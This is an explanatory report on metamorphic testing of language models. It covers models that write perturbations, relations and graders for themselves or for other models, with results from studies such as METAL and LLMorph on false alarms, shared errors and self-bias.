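# Language models that write tests for themselves and for each other

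## What it means for a model to write its own tests

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. Developers and researchers test these models constantly, and language models write a growing share of the tests. The model that writes a test may be the one being tested or a different one.

In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) asked a model for the sentiment of an Amazon review that read "A well-made product, does what it supposed to do". The model answered "Positive". They then swapped a few neighbouring letters, which gave "A well-maed product, dose what it supposde to do", and asked again. The model passed the test because its answer was still "Positive", as it should be when a few typing slips leave the customer's opinion unchanged. Another review, "Nothing - All good for purpose.", was labelled positive, but the label changed to negative after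 the review lost some letters ("Nohin! All od fr purpe"). That failure may reflect a problem with the test rather than the model, since a human reader might also struggle with the damaged text.

In the METAL experiments, the *test writer* that damaged the letters was sometimes an ordinary program and sometimes a language model. From here on, the term means a model that produces test inputs, questions, relations or scenarios. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to an input, such as a typo or a synonym. The *target* is the model being tested, in this case the one that labels the review. A *grader* is a model that scores the target's output. The review test hardly needs one, because a line of code can compare two labels, but grading an essay takes much more work. An *answer key* is the set of answers that count as correct, whoever supplied them. An *oracle* is any means of deciding whether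 an output is right, such as an answer key or the rule that the label must stay the same.

### The oracle problem

The word "oracle" comes from software engineering. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and defines it as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The paper judges real oracles against the ground truth, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In general an oracle cannot be both. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check the outputs by hand, and the cost of that labour limits how much testing anyone does.

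For sentiment analysis, the obvious oracle is a collection of reviews that people have labelled. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why such collections are rarely big enough. Language models react strongly to phrasing and their failures can be sparse, so it may take millions of inputs to be confident in a model, and few teams can hire enough annotators to label that many. Teams that build on a ready-made model usually start with no labelled data of their own. On open-ended tasks, annotators may not even agree on what a correct output looks like. The lack of a known correct answer for most possible inputs is called the oracle problem.

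### Metamorphic relations

The letter-swapping test worked without anyone knowing whether the review was positive because it used a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. The tester changes a source input to get a second one, runs the target on both and compares the outputs. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Hyun and colleagues write the rule as M(x, q) = M(P(x), q), where M is the target, x the review, q the instruction ("analyse the sentiment") and P the perturbation.

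*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the relation as any condition on two or more inputs and their outputs that a correct system must satisfy, so the outputs need not be equal. For instance, replacing a word with its antonym should often change the label, and a search engine should return no more results for two keywords than for one of them alone.

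The idea is older than language models. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it for ordinary software in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Proving that no shorter route exists is hard if the network is large. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back must have the same length, so the tester can swap the start and the destination, run the program again and compare the two distances. The tester can also split the route at an intermediate stop and check that the lengths of the two legs add up to the original total. Chen and colleagues show that such checks expose a bug in a sample program whose first output looks plausible. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, point to still earlier work that checked numerical programs against mathematical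 identities. Their own example is the sine function. Few people know the sine of 12, but it must equal the sine of π − 12.

Barr and colleagues call a valid metamorphic relation complete but unsound, because every correct system passes and so do some faulty ones. For example, a target that labels every review "Positive" passes every letter-swapping test. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two statements, that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If a model accepts both, a tester can see the contradiction without doing the arithmetic, but a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent and passes the check. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on such pairs. After correcting for a tendency to answer yes, they found that contradictions accounted for between 30%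 and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The check could not distinguish the remaining cases from agreement on the truth.

Natural language adds a difficulty, because the relation holds only if the perturbation preserves the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models, using 36 relations, and on average 18% of the tests failed. The group checked 937 of the violations by hand and judged around 62% to be real faults. A failed test is therefore a reason to look more closely, and a raw count of failures overstates how often the target model is wrong.

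### Why give the job to a model

Good tests are expensive when people write them. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the hardest, drew on nearly 1,000 subject experts and needed a $500,000 prize pool, according to *EternalMath* (2026), which argues for mathematics problems that a program generates and checks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used a model to write work requests like those that people in different occupations might send to a chatbot. They put the cost of their queries below $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark whose tasks come from working professionals. They concede that the GDPval tasks are better because they test more advanced abilities and are closer to what people produce at work.

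Other projects report similar savings. *A2RBench* (2026) reports a cost of $0.016 for each of its 1,054 model-written reasoning puzzles, compared with $25 to $50 for a hand-made one, an estimate based on typical expert wages. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, can be updated automatically in one to two hours for about $30, and manual checks of samples found 96% of its answers correct. That is good accuracy for the price, but a model that answered every question correctly would still lose about four points to errors in the answer key, which matters when the leading models are only a point or two apart.

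Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that the top models' scores were nearly indistinguishable on 29 of them. Older benchmarks tended to have this problem more, although the trend with age alone was modest. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private. The paper's suggested remedies include regularly renewing the questions, which a model that writes tests can do cheaply. The data do not show that model-written tests stay useful longer. Benchmarks assembled by experts distinguished top models better than others of similar age, and the fully synthetic ones are still too new to judge.

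The third problem is leakage. New benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes, and from there they get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this by giving base models, which have had only the first stage of training, a test question and letting them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other questions from the same test with their solutions, and in one case a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. That change in ranking is hard to dismiss, even though the correction is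 harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised.

Questions written on the day of the test cannot have leaked beforehand, which is perhaps the best argument for using a model to write them. But a model that reproduces HumanEval problems when generating text freely might also reproduce them when asked for new programming problems.

### Self-examination, cross-examination and the division of jobs

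*Self-examination* is testing a model with tests it wrote itself, and *cross-examination* is testing it with tests a different model wrote. Hyun and colleagues use both terms this way and compare the two methods. *LM vs LM* (2023) uses *cross-examination* in its courtroom sense, where one model asks another a series of questions about a claim the other has made, to try to draw out a contradiction. To avoid confusion, the courtroom method is called *follow-up questioning* in the rest of this report.

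Both definitions concern only who writes the test, and leave open who supplies the correct answer and who grades. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, have a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then have the same model answer it. The model writes the test and takes it. It also supplies the answer key, since "none of the above" is correct only if the rewrite succeeded. The model's answer is then compared with the key by a fixed rule. Models sometimes fail these questions, either because the rewrite did not make "none of the above" correct or because the model could not answer a question it had rewritten correctly.

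In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), four models each wrote 100 questions and graded the other three models' answers to them. The resulting ranking, with Claude first and Vicuna-13B last, matched the order on a popular leaderboard based on human votes. This match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparison included only four models.

An answer can also come from outside the models. *MUCH* (2025) is a collection of claims that models made in answer to factual questions. A grader used passages from the relevant Wikipedia page to label each claim as factual or not, at a total cost of about $50. The table lists the main ways to split the jobs.

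| Arrangement | Test writer | What settles the correct answer | Grader | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model does all | the target | the target's own answer key | the target | a quiz that a model sets, sits and marks |
| A second model writes the tests | a second model | a metamorphic relation | a program that compares labels | Hyun and colleagues |
| A second model grades | GPT-5-mini | comparison with a reference model's response | a judge model | Wan and colleagues |
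| The answer comes from a document | a person or any model | a Wikipedia page | a model given the page | *MUCH* |
| The answer comes from a program | a model | the result of running code | a comparison with that result | *A2RBench* |

A model that writes, takes and grades its own test can show *self-bias*, the advantage it gains on a benchmark it wrote, and *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. When the correct answers come from a document or a program, the model no longer decides them, but the test writer still chooses the questions.

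The central worry about all these arrangements is that models may share blind spots. Suppose that a target treats two drugs as safe together when they are not. A test writer with the same gap is unlikely to write a question about that pair, and a grader with the same gap will mark the wrong answer as right. *ELAIPBench* (2025) makes a similar point about test writers, noting that the depth of model-written questions on research papers is limited by how well the model understands the material. How often two models accept the same false claim depends on how much their errors overlap. If they wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5%, but if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, both will accept 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found that real errors do overlap, and that choosing two models from different developers helps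 less than one would hope. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activations, mixed pairs made less correlated errors than pairs from the same developer (0.26 against 0.36), yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, it rose slightly. A model's agreement with itself is not reassuring either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models on clinical cases and found that those whose judgements best matched their own earlier outputs also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

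## How a model writes perturbations and relations

In some metamorphic tests, a person chooses the relation, for instance that a few typos should not change a review's sentiment label, and the language model only has to alter the text. In others, the model also has to propose the relation, which is harder.

### METAL's templates and perturbations

In METAL, the source of the letter-swapping example in the previous section, Hyun and colleagues define five templates. Each template is a relation with blanks, which the tester fills in with a target M, a text x, a prompt q that states the task, and a perturbation P.

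| Template | In symbols | In words | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | M(x, q) = M(P(x), q) | Both outputs are the same | Labels that should survive typos or synonyms |
| Discrepancy | M(x, q) ≠ M(P(x), q) | The outputs differ | Labels that should change when the meaning does |
| Set equivalence | M(x, q) = o for every o in O | Every output in a set matches the original one | Equal treatment of different users; repeated runs |
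| Distance | D(M(x, q), M(P(x), q)) ≤ α | The outputs are no further apart than a threshold | Summaries, free answers, ranked lists, running time |
| Set distance | D(M(x, q), o) ≤ α for every o in O | Every output in a set stays within the threshold | Free text over repeated runs |

O is the collection of outputs the target gives for several versions of a text, or for the same text entered several times. D measures how far apart two outputs are, and α is the largest distance that still counts as a pass.

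Two labels can be compared directly, but two summaries of the same article will hardly ever match word for word. Hyun and colleagues therefore used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity reached 0.6. For ranked lists of ten items, they set the limit at an average shift of two places. The failure rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Llama 2 failed 99% of the summary tests, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two of its summaries of an unchanged article also fall below the cut-off.

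The 13 perturbations work on characters, words or whole sentences, and Hyun and colleagues also sort them by their expected effect on meaning.

| Level | Meaning should stay the same | Meaning should change | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | replace, delete, add, swap or shuffle characters; add spaces; convert to "leet" spelling ("apple" becomes "4ppl3") | | |
| Word | replace words with synonyms; add random words | replace words with antonyms | |
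| Sentence | remove sentences | replace sentences with unrelated ones | state the user's demographic group |

The demographic perturbation adds a sentence saying that the text comes from a person of a certain gender, age, race or sexual orientation, with 21 options. The output should not depend on this sentence.

The sorting is only a rule of thumb. Removing a sentence from a long news article may do no harm, but removing one from a two-sentence review can take away the opinion. Hyun and colleagues partly allowed for this by picking ten of the 13 perturbations for each task, leaving out sentence removal, for example, where the inputs were only a sentence or two long.

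They then produced each perturbation in four ways, once with an ordinary function and once with each of three models: Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The prompts are short. The one for synonyms follows the text to be changed and reads "Please randomly replace a maximum of three synonyms for each sentence". Ten perturbations, four ways of producing them and six tasks make 240 relations for robustness alone.

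A few lines of code can swap letters. A model is more useful for choosing synonyms, because the right synonym depends on the rest of the sentence, which a program that looks up one word at a time doesn't take into account. A fixed procedure for paraphrasing a whole sentence is even harder to write.

### A test from start to finish

Metamorphic tests of this kind are now largely automatic. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool whose user supplies a target, a list of unlabelled texts, a prompt for each task and a choice of relations. The tool runs a test for every combination, using the same task prompt for the original and the perturbed text, and records whether the relation held. Each text takes two or three calls to a model.

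In one example, the target is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question is which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the target to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it contains no answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown" at first, but wrote "cirque" after the tool added random spaces to the input. Under the relation, extra spaces should not change the answer, so the tool reported a failure. It did so without any information about which answer was correct. The correct answer was "unknown", because the passage states where glaciers form, not what they form. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the prompt ruled out outside knowledge.

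LLMorph uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding a random sentence at the end, and a model for harder ones. Its paraphrasing prompt asks the model to paraphrase a text and adds "Only output the changed text, nothing else", presumably because any introductory remark would otherwise end up in the test. The prompt comes with a few worked examples. The user can choose which model does the perturbing, but the default is the model being tested, so users who keep the default are having a model help write its own test, perhaps without meaning to.

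### Asking a model for new relations

Most studies of model-proposed relations concern ordinary software, where experts can be fairly sure whether a relation must hold. Luu, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, asked ChatGPT to propose relations and had domain experts judge them. Zheng and colleagues, who reviewed 93 studies of metamorphic testing and language models, report that ChatGPT found correct relations for some of the nine systems in that experiment, including systems that nobody had tested this way. Many of its other proposals were vague, wrong or impossible to justify.

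In a larger study, *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked two models to propose relations for 37 programs from earlier research. Of GPT-3.5's proposals, 34% were valid for the program in question, compared with 50% of GPT-4's. Most of the valid ones (83% and 88%, respectively) had not appeared in earlier studies, so about 28% of GPT-3.5's proposals and 44% of GPT-4's were both valid and new. A new relation isn't necessarily useful, since it may be missing from the literature because it is dull. Both models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a tester who used GPT-4's proposals without checking them would have relied on invalid relations half the time.

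A valid relation is not necessarily useful. *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (Shin, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Siemens Industry Software, whose staff chose four technical documents about simulation programs, 83 pages in total. Asking GPT-4 for relations in a single request produced nothing meaningful, so Shin and colleagues broke the job into steps. They explained the aim to GPT-4, gave it a document, asked it to find the sentences about inputs and outputs, and then asked it to rewrite those sentences as relations.

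This produced 50 relations, and three Siemens practitioners gave 64 assessments of them. They found the relation easy to understand in 77% of the assessments, and in 64% they thought it captured something testers ought to consider. But they agreed that the relation helped to work out the expected output for a given input in only 18 of the 64 assessments, and disagreed in 27. One practitioner wrote that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders, but too generic to turn into tests. The documents may partly explain this, since Siemens could not share its confidential requirements.

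In Shin and colleagues' example of an online shop, adding a filter to a search should reduce the number of results or refine them to match the filter more closely. This relation is plausible but can go wrong. If "reduce" means strictly fewer, the relation is false, because a filter for red shoes removes nothing from a list that contains only red shoes. If "refine" is enough for a pass, the relation holds, but a program has no clear way to check it. The version that always holds is that adding a filter should never increase the number of results.

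A relation also has to become code before it can run. In a separate experiment, Shin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten relations for a web application, together with a description of the functions it could call, and checked the resulting programs line by line. Of 136 statements, 107 (79%) were correct, which left an average of about three faulty statements per relation. Many were easy to repair, such as ten that used an ampersand where the language needs a comma. Others would have spoiled the test without an obvious sign. One program checked that a page was an error page when it should have checked the opposite, and five called a function that GPT-3.5 had made up to carry out most of the test.

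Later systems do better by adding checks on the model's output. Zheng and colleagues describe one for a thermal-hydraulic safety program, in which a model checks its own proposals against domain rules and experts send back corrections. It recovered all 44 relations experts had identified and added 24 more. Another system takes pairs of inputs that programmers had written into existing tests and has a model write a general function that turns one input into the other. It succeeded for over 72% of the incomplete relations it started from.

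Zheng and colleagues warn that the labour of checking relations, a "validity bottleneck", may replace the labour of finding them. In a few fields, such as the optimisation problems in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), relations can be proved mathematically, but elsewhere somebody has to judge whether they hold. Zheng and colleagues suggest expert review, comparison with specifications and existing tests, and having several models criticise each other's proposals. Expert review is expensive. Running a candidate relation on a trusted program will expose many bad relations, but it will also reject a good one if the program has the fault that the relation would have caught. Several models may accept the same false relation because their errors can overlap, as described in the previous section.

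### How a generated test goes wrong

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the target. If the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ (say, x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁), then the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ (say, they are equal). The formula shows where a false alarm can come from. The perturbed text may not satisfy Rᵢ, the comparison may misjudge Rₒ, or the implication may be false.

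The bad examples in METAL are failures of Rᵢ. One of the models turned "Atlan Jayne will leave Qantas tomorrow" into "Atlhn Jaycezwqil jqave Qnotas aorytou". Suppose the task is to sort news into categories. If the label changes from business to something else, the test counts a failure, though a human reader could not have sorted the second text either. If the label happens to stay the same, the test counts a pass, which is little evidence of how well the target handles ordinary typos.

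The other example is the question "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" A model replaced words with synonyms and produced "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" Each swap is defensible alone, since a body can be a dead body and "simply" can stand in for "but" in a phrase like "nothing but". Together, the swaps make the question unintelligible. A target that answered "smoking" to the original and asked for clarification of the altered version would fail the test even though it behaved sensibly.

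Sometimes the test writer returns the text unchanged. Under the equivalence template, any target that behaves consistently will pass such a test, so enough of these copies will make a fragile target look robust. A copy causes a false alarm under the discrepancy template, which requires a different output even though the input is identical. Hyun and colleagues count a perturbed text as a copy if its similarity to the original is 0.98 or more, and give it a quality of zero when they score how effective a relation is.

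A perturbation can also be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Cho and colleagues point out that "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" should get the same answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise a sentiment score. Zheng and colleagues use a similar swap, "good" for "excellent", as their textbook example of a valid relation, which works because their hypothetical target only chooses between positive, neutral and negative. Whether the relation holds depends on how finely the target reports its answer, and a prompt that only asks a model to replace some synonyms doesn't include that information.

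Some tests fail because of how they compare answers, not because of the perturbation. A target asked how Charles I and Charles II were related may say "son" one time and "successor" the next. Both answers are correct, but they aren't similar enough to pass.

### False alarms in half a million tests

To find out how common this is, Cho and colleagues first collected relations from the literature. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and extracted 191 different relations for 24 language tasks. Most require equal outputs, but some are more inventive. For instance, adding emphatic adverbs to a review should make its sentiment stronger, and the list of names extracted from two sentences put together should combine the lists from each.

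Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations in LLMorph and ran them on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, scoring sentiment and naming the relation between two things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an openly available model. Ordinary code handled 15 of the relations, and Hermes 2 made the more complex changes for all three models. Hermes 2 therefore wrote some of its own tests, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias. They chose it because usage limits made GPT-4 impractical.

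Failure rates varied widely around the 18% average, mentioned in the previous section, for more than 561,000 tests. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 18% and Hermes 2 21%. The rate was 12% for questions about a passage and 32% for naming relations. Individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. Two that almost never failed are easy to satisfy. One, for example, requires only that if one statement implies a second and the second implies a third, the target does not call the first and third contradictory. The relation with the 80% rate swaps the two things in a one-way relationship and expects the answer to reverse, for example from "parent" to "child". Cho and colleagues list it among their most productive relations but warn that the naming task has many acceptable answers, which inflates the count of failures.

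Because the benchmarks came with labels, Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with an ordinary answer key.

| | First answer matches the label | First answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation fails | about 11% | about 10% |

The target's first answer was wrong according to the label in about 37% of the tests, and the relation failed in only about 10 in every 37 of those. It missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong first answers, usually because the target made a similar mistake on the perturbed text. The relation also failed in 11% of all tests even though the first answer was right. Some of these failures are faults on the perturbed text that the answer key could not have caught, and some are false alarms. Where labels exist, they clearly find more faults.

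Three of the researchers read a sample of failures, three drawn at random from each combination of target, task and relation, and found that 62% were real faults. The paper gives the sample's total as 937 in its introduction and 967 with its results; the sampling design fits 967 better. Every combination counted equally, so the share of real faults among all failures could differ from 62%, because it depends on how many failures each relation produced. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70% across relations and tasks, so the choice of relation matters more than the average. Earlier metamorphic tests of language software had reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, so testing large language models does not seem to have made the problem much worse.

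Bad perturbations were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a misspelling relation turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison did not treat two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as equivalent. Only one failure in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for its input. But the researchers had picked the 36 relations from published work, partly because they were easy to understand. Relations newly written by a model would presumably include more bad ones.

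Repeating failed tests does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed every time, so most failures were not random flukes. Among the failures that people had judged, however, 46% of those due to a bad perturbation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine ones, because a garbled text remains garbled in every run. Keeping only the failures that always recur would therefore favour the worst kind of false alarm. Repetition does help with bad comparisons, which seldom persisted through all ten runs.

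### Checking the meaning before counting a failure

A better remedy is to inspect the perturbed text. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for a single job, such as labelling film reviews or sorting software bug reports. Their method hides each word in turn to find the one that most affects the small model's prediction. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, then removes that word or replaces it with a weaker one. For example, it changes "superb" to "good" in "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak". In another version of the test, it adds a distracting word that has misled the small model before.

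Every new text then goes through two checks. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the original x with the perturbed text x′ in both directions, and the lower of the two probabilities has to exceed 0.08:

min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)) > 0.08

Both directions are necessary. "The acting was superb" follows from the full sentence about the acting and the plot, so checking only that direction would let the test writer drop half of the review. The other check, for fluency, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how surprising each text is. The perturbed text must not be much more surprising than the original.

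The checks changed which method appeared to find more faults. When a program deleted the most influential word from film reviews, the label from one target, DistilBERT, changed in 17.57% of cases, but the rate fell to 1.71% after Chen and Besenk threw out the texts that failed a check. When gpt-oss-20b rewrote the sentence around the word instead, the rate fell from 7.10% to 2.54%. Across 24 combinations of target, dataset and way of choosing the word, rewriting by the model found verified failures in 4.27% of cases on average, and plain deletion in 1.48%. The model takes 4.71 seconds for each text, compared with 0.22 seconds for the rule-based methods, but the extra time may be worthwhile if it saves people from reading useless failures.

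To evaluate the checks, Chen and Besenk paid annotators to judge 383 pairs of texts. According to the annotators, 94.7% of the perturbed texts that passed the meaning check kept their original label. The counts imply that about 82% of all the perturbed texts did, so the check improved on a rate that was already high. It also rejected 66 texts that the annotators considered valid, more than a quarter of the valid ones. That is tolerable when new tests are very easy to generate, but it may remove unusual wordings that would have exposed a fault. The fluency check helped less. The annotators found 76% of the texts that passed it natural, compared with about 70% of all the texts.

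The automatic checks also accepted crude perturbations more often than people did. When a program inserted random trigger words, 31% of the results passed both checks, but the annotators found only 9% of them valid. For the model's rewrites that removed or weakened a word, the shares were much closer, at 81% and 74%. A comparison that used only the automatic checks would therefore understate the advantage of having a model write the perturbations.

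The threshold of 0.08 is very low for a probability. Chen and Besenk chose it by looking for a bend in the curve of how many failures remained at each setting, and they admit that this could bias the outcome. In one of their examples, the test writer turned "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence scores 0.65 for meaning and is fluent enough, so it passes both checks, even though a target would hardly be making a mistake if it changed its label from positive to negative.

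## Do self-written perturbations find fewer faults?

A model that misreads a certain kind of text may also be unlikely to write that kind of text in a test. If so, self-examination should find fewer faults than cross-examination. The most direct evidence on perturbations comes from METAL, in which Hyun and colleagues had each of three models perturb texts for itself and for the other two. This is a *crossed design*, in which every model in one role is paired with every model in the other.

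### Scoring a perturbation

Comparing test writers by failure rate alone would favour the one that does the most damage to the text, since any target will stumble over gibberish. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiply the failure rate by a measure of text quality:

effectiveness = failure rate × quality

Suppose one writer's perturbations make the target fail 40% of its tests and have a quality of 0.70. Their effectiveness is 0.28. Another writer garbles the texts so badly that the target fails 90% of its tests, but the quality is only 0.20, so the effectiveness is lower, at 0.18.

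To calculate quality, an algorithm splits the original and the perturbed text into sentences and measures how similar they are on average, using the sentence encoder described in the previous section. Near-identical copies get zero, as mentioned there. For all other texts, the algorithm adjusts the similarity for length:

quality = similarity × (sentences after ÷ sentences before)

If a writer replaces words in a ten-sentence article and the similarity is 0.70, the quality is also 0.70. If the writer also drops two sentences and the similarity stays at 0.70, the quality falls to 0.56. A relation's quality is the average over all its texts.

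Hyun and colleagues first used the score to compare types of perturbation. Leet spelling was the most effective when the task was detecting toxic comments, sorting news or summarising. Shuffling or swapping letters worked best on sentiment analysis, while synonyms and random extra words worked well on answering questions and drawing up ranked lists.

They also measured how much each perturbation adds to a combination. If two relations together score 0.30 and a third raises the score to 0.45, the third contributes 0.15. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages these contributions over every order in which the relations could be added. By this measure, changes to characters contributed most in tasks that output a label, and changes to words contributed most in tasks that output free text. Input length may explain the difference, because a few typos matter more in a one-line review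 than in a long article.

A weakness of the score is that adding sentences raises the quality, just as dropping them lowers it, and nothing caps the result at 1. If a writer adds five sentences to the ten-sentence article and the similarity stays at 0.70, the quality is 1.05, higher than any ten-sentence paraphrase can get.

Antonym swaps are also hard to score. A good swap changes the meaning, so a measure that rewards similarity lowers its score. Rewarding difference instead doesn't help much, because sentence encoders tend to treat "the film was good" and "the film was bad" as similar. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) reports that METAL rewarded difference for perturbations meant to change the meaning. But METAL's published algorithm contains only the rule for similarity, so it is unclear which rule produced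 the published scores.

A less obvious problem is that METAL averages the quality of the texts before multiplying by the failure rate. If five of ten perturbed texts are readable, with a quality of 0.9, and five are garbled, with a quality of 0.2, the average quality is 0.55. A target that fails on five texts then gives an effectiveness of 0.275, whether those five are the readable ones or the garbled ones. Multiplying text by text would give 0.45 if the failures were on the readable texts and 0.10 if they were on the garbled ones. The algorithm in the 2025 paper multiplies text by text, but the results below come from the older method.

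### METAL's results for each writer and target

The table gives the average effectiveness of the robustness tests. Each row is a target, and each column is a source of perturbations. A higher score means the perturbations exposed more failures, after adjusting for quality.

| Target | PaLM | ChatGPT | Llama 2 | Hand-written functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | **0.09** | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
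| ChatGPT | 0.13 | **0.28** | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.12** | 0.26 |

The scores in bold are for self-examination. Hyun and colleagues concluded that self-examination and cross-examination are both feasible, and that ChatGPT wrote effective tests for every target. They did not average the self-written scores and compare them with the rest, so the calculations below are not theirs.

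The three self-written scores average about 0.16 and the six cross-written ones about 0.24, so the self-written perturbations were roughly a third less effective. On this evidence, perturbations written by a second model were no better on average than the hand-written functions, which are only a few lines of code and also average 0.24. ChatGPT's perturbations did slightly better, at 0.27.

These averages mix the effect of self-writing with differences in ability. PaLM and Llama 2 may be poor test writers, and some targets are more fragile than others. One way to allow for this is to predict each self-written score as its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, using only the nine model-written scores. For Llama 2, that is 0.26 + 0.18 − 0.21 = 0.23.

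| Model | Score on its own tests | Predicted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.28 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.11 |

PaLM and Llama 2 score lower on their own tests than their general strength as writers would suggest, but ChatGPT doesn't. Ratios may suit the score better than differences because it is a product, and they show the same pattern. PaLM is about 30% below its predicted score and Llama 2 about 43% below, while ChatGPT is 2% above.

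The result for Llama 2 is the most striking. It has the highest score of the three targets, which makes it the most fragile, when the perturbations come from hand-written functions, PaLM or ChatGPT. But its score is the lowest when it writes the perturbations itself, so a tester who relied only on those would have ranked it as the most robust.

### How much weight the results can carry

The gap depends entirely on Llama 2. In the four model-written scores that remain without it, PaLM and ChatGPT average 0.185 on their own tests and 0.175 on each other's, so the disadvantage of self-writing disappears. PaLM's shortfall of 0.06 comes partly from its high score against Llama 2 (0.35), which raises the predicted score for everything PaLM writes. PaLM's perturbations also scored low against ChatGPT, at 0.13.

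The three writers can be assigned to the three targets, one writer each, in six ways. If self-writing were a strong handicap, the total should be lowest when each model tests itself. That total is 0.49, the second lowest. The lowest is 0.47, when PaLM and ChatGPT test each other and Llama 2 tests itself. Even if self-testing had the lowest total, the evidence would be weak, because any given assignment has a one in six chance of ranking lowest.

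Hyun and colleagues give no significance test or measure of score variation for this table. They ran everything five times, opened a new session for each request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and varied whether the original or the perturbed text came first. These are sensible precautions, but repeating tests on three models does not show whether a fourth model would behave the same way.

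The models are also old, all dating from 2023. ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM was an early version offered to developers, and Llama 2 was the smallest in its series, with 7 billion parameters, compressed to run on modest hardware. Llama 2 accounted for most of the effect and was much the smallest of the three, so its result may not generalize to larger models.

### Other reasons for a low score

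Even if the pattern is real, shared blind spots are only one explanation. A model may also process its own wording more easily. It assigns fairly high probability to the text it writes, so a self-written perturbation may be less unusual to the target than one from elsewhere. The target would then pass because the test is easy for it, even if the test writer overlooked nothing.

Some researchers design their experiments to avoid this. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 600 school science questions. Each model answered the original questions and then versions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged. Swapping models was meant to prevent "style echo", in which a model benefits from a style like its own. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the paraphrased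 questions.

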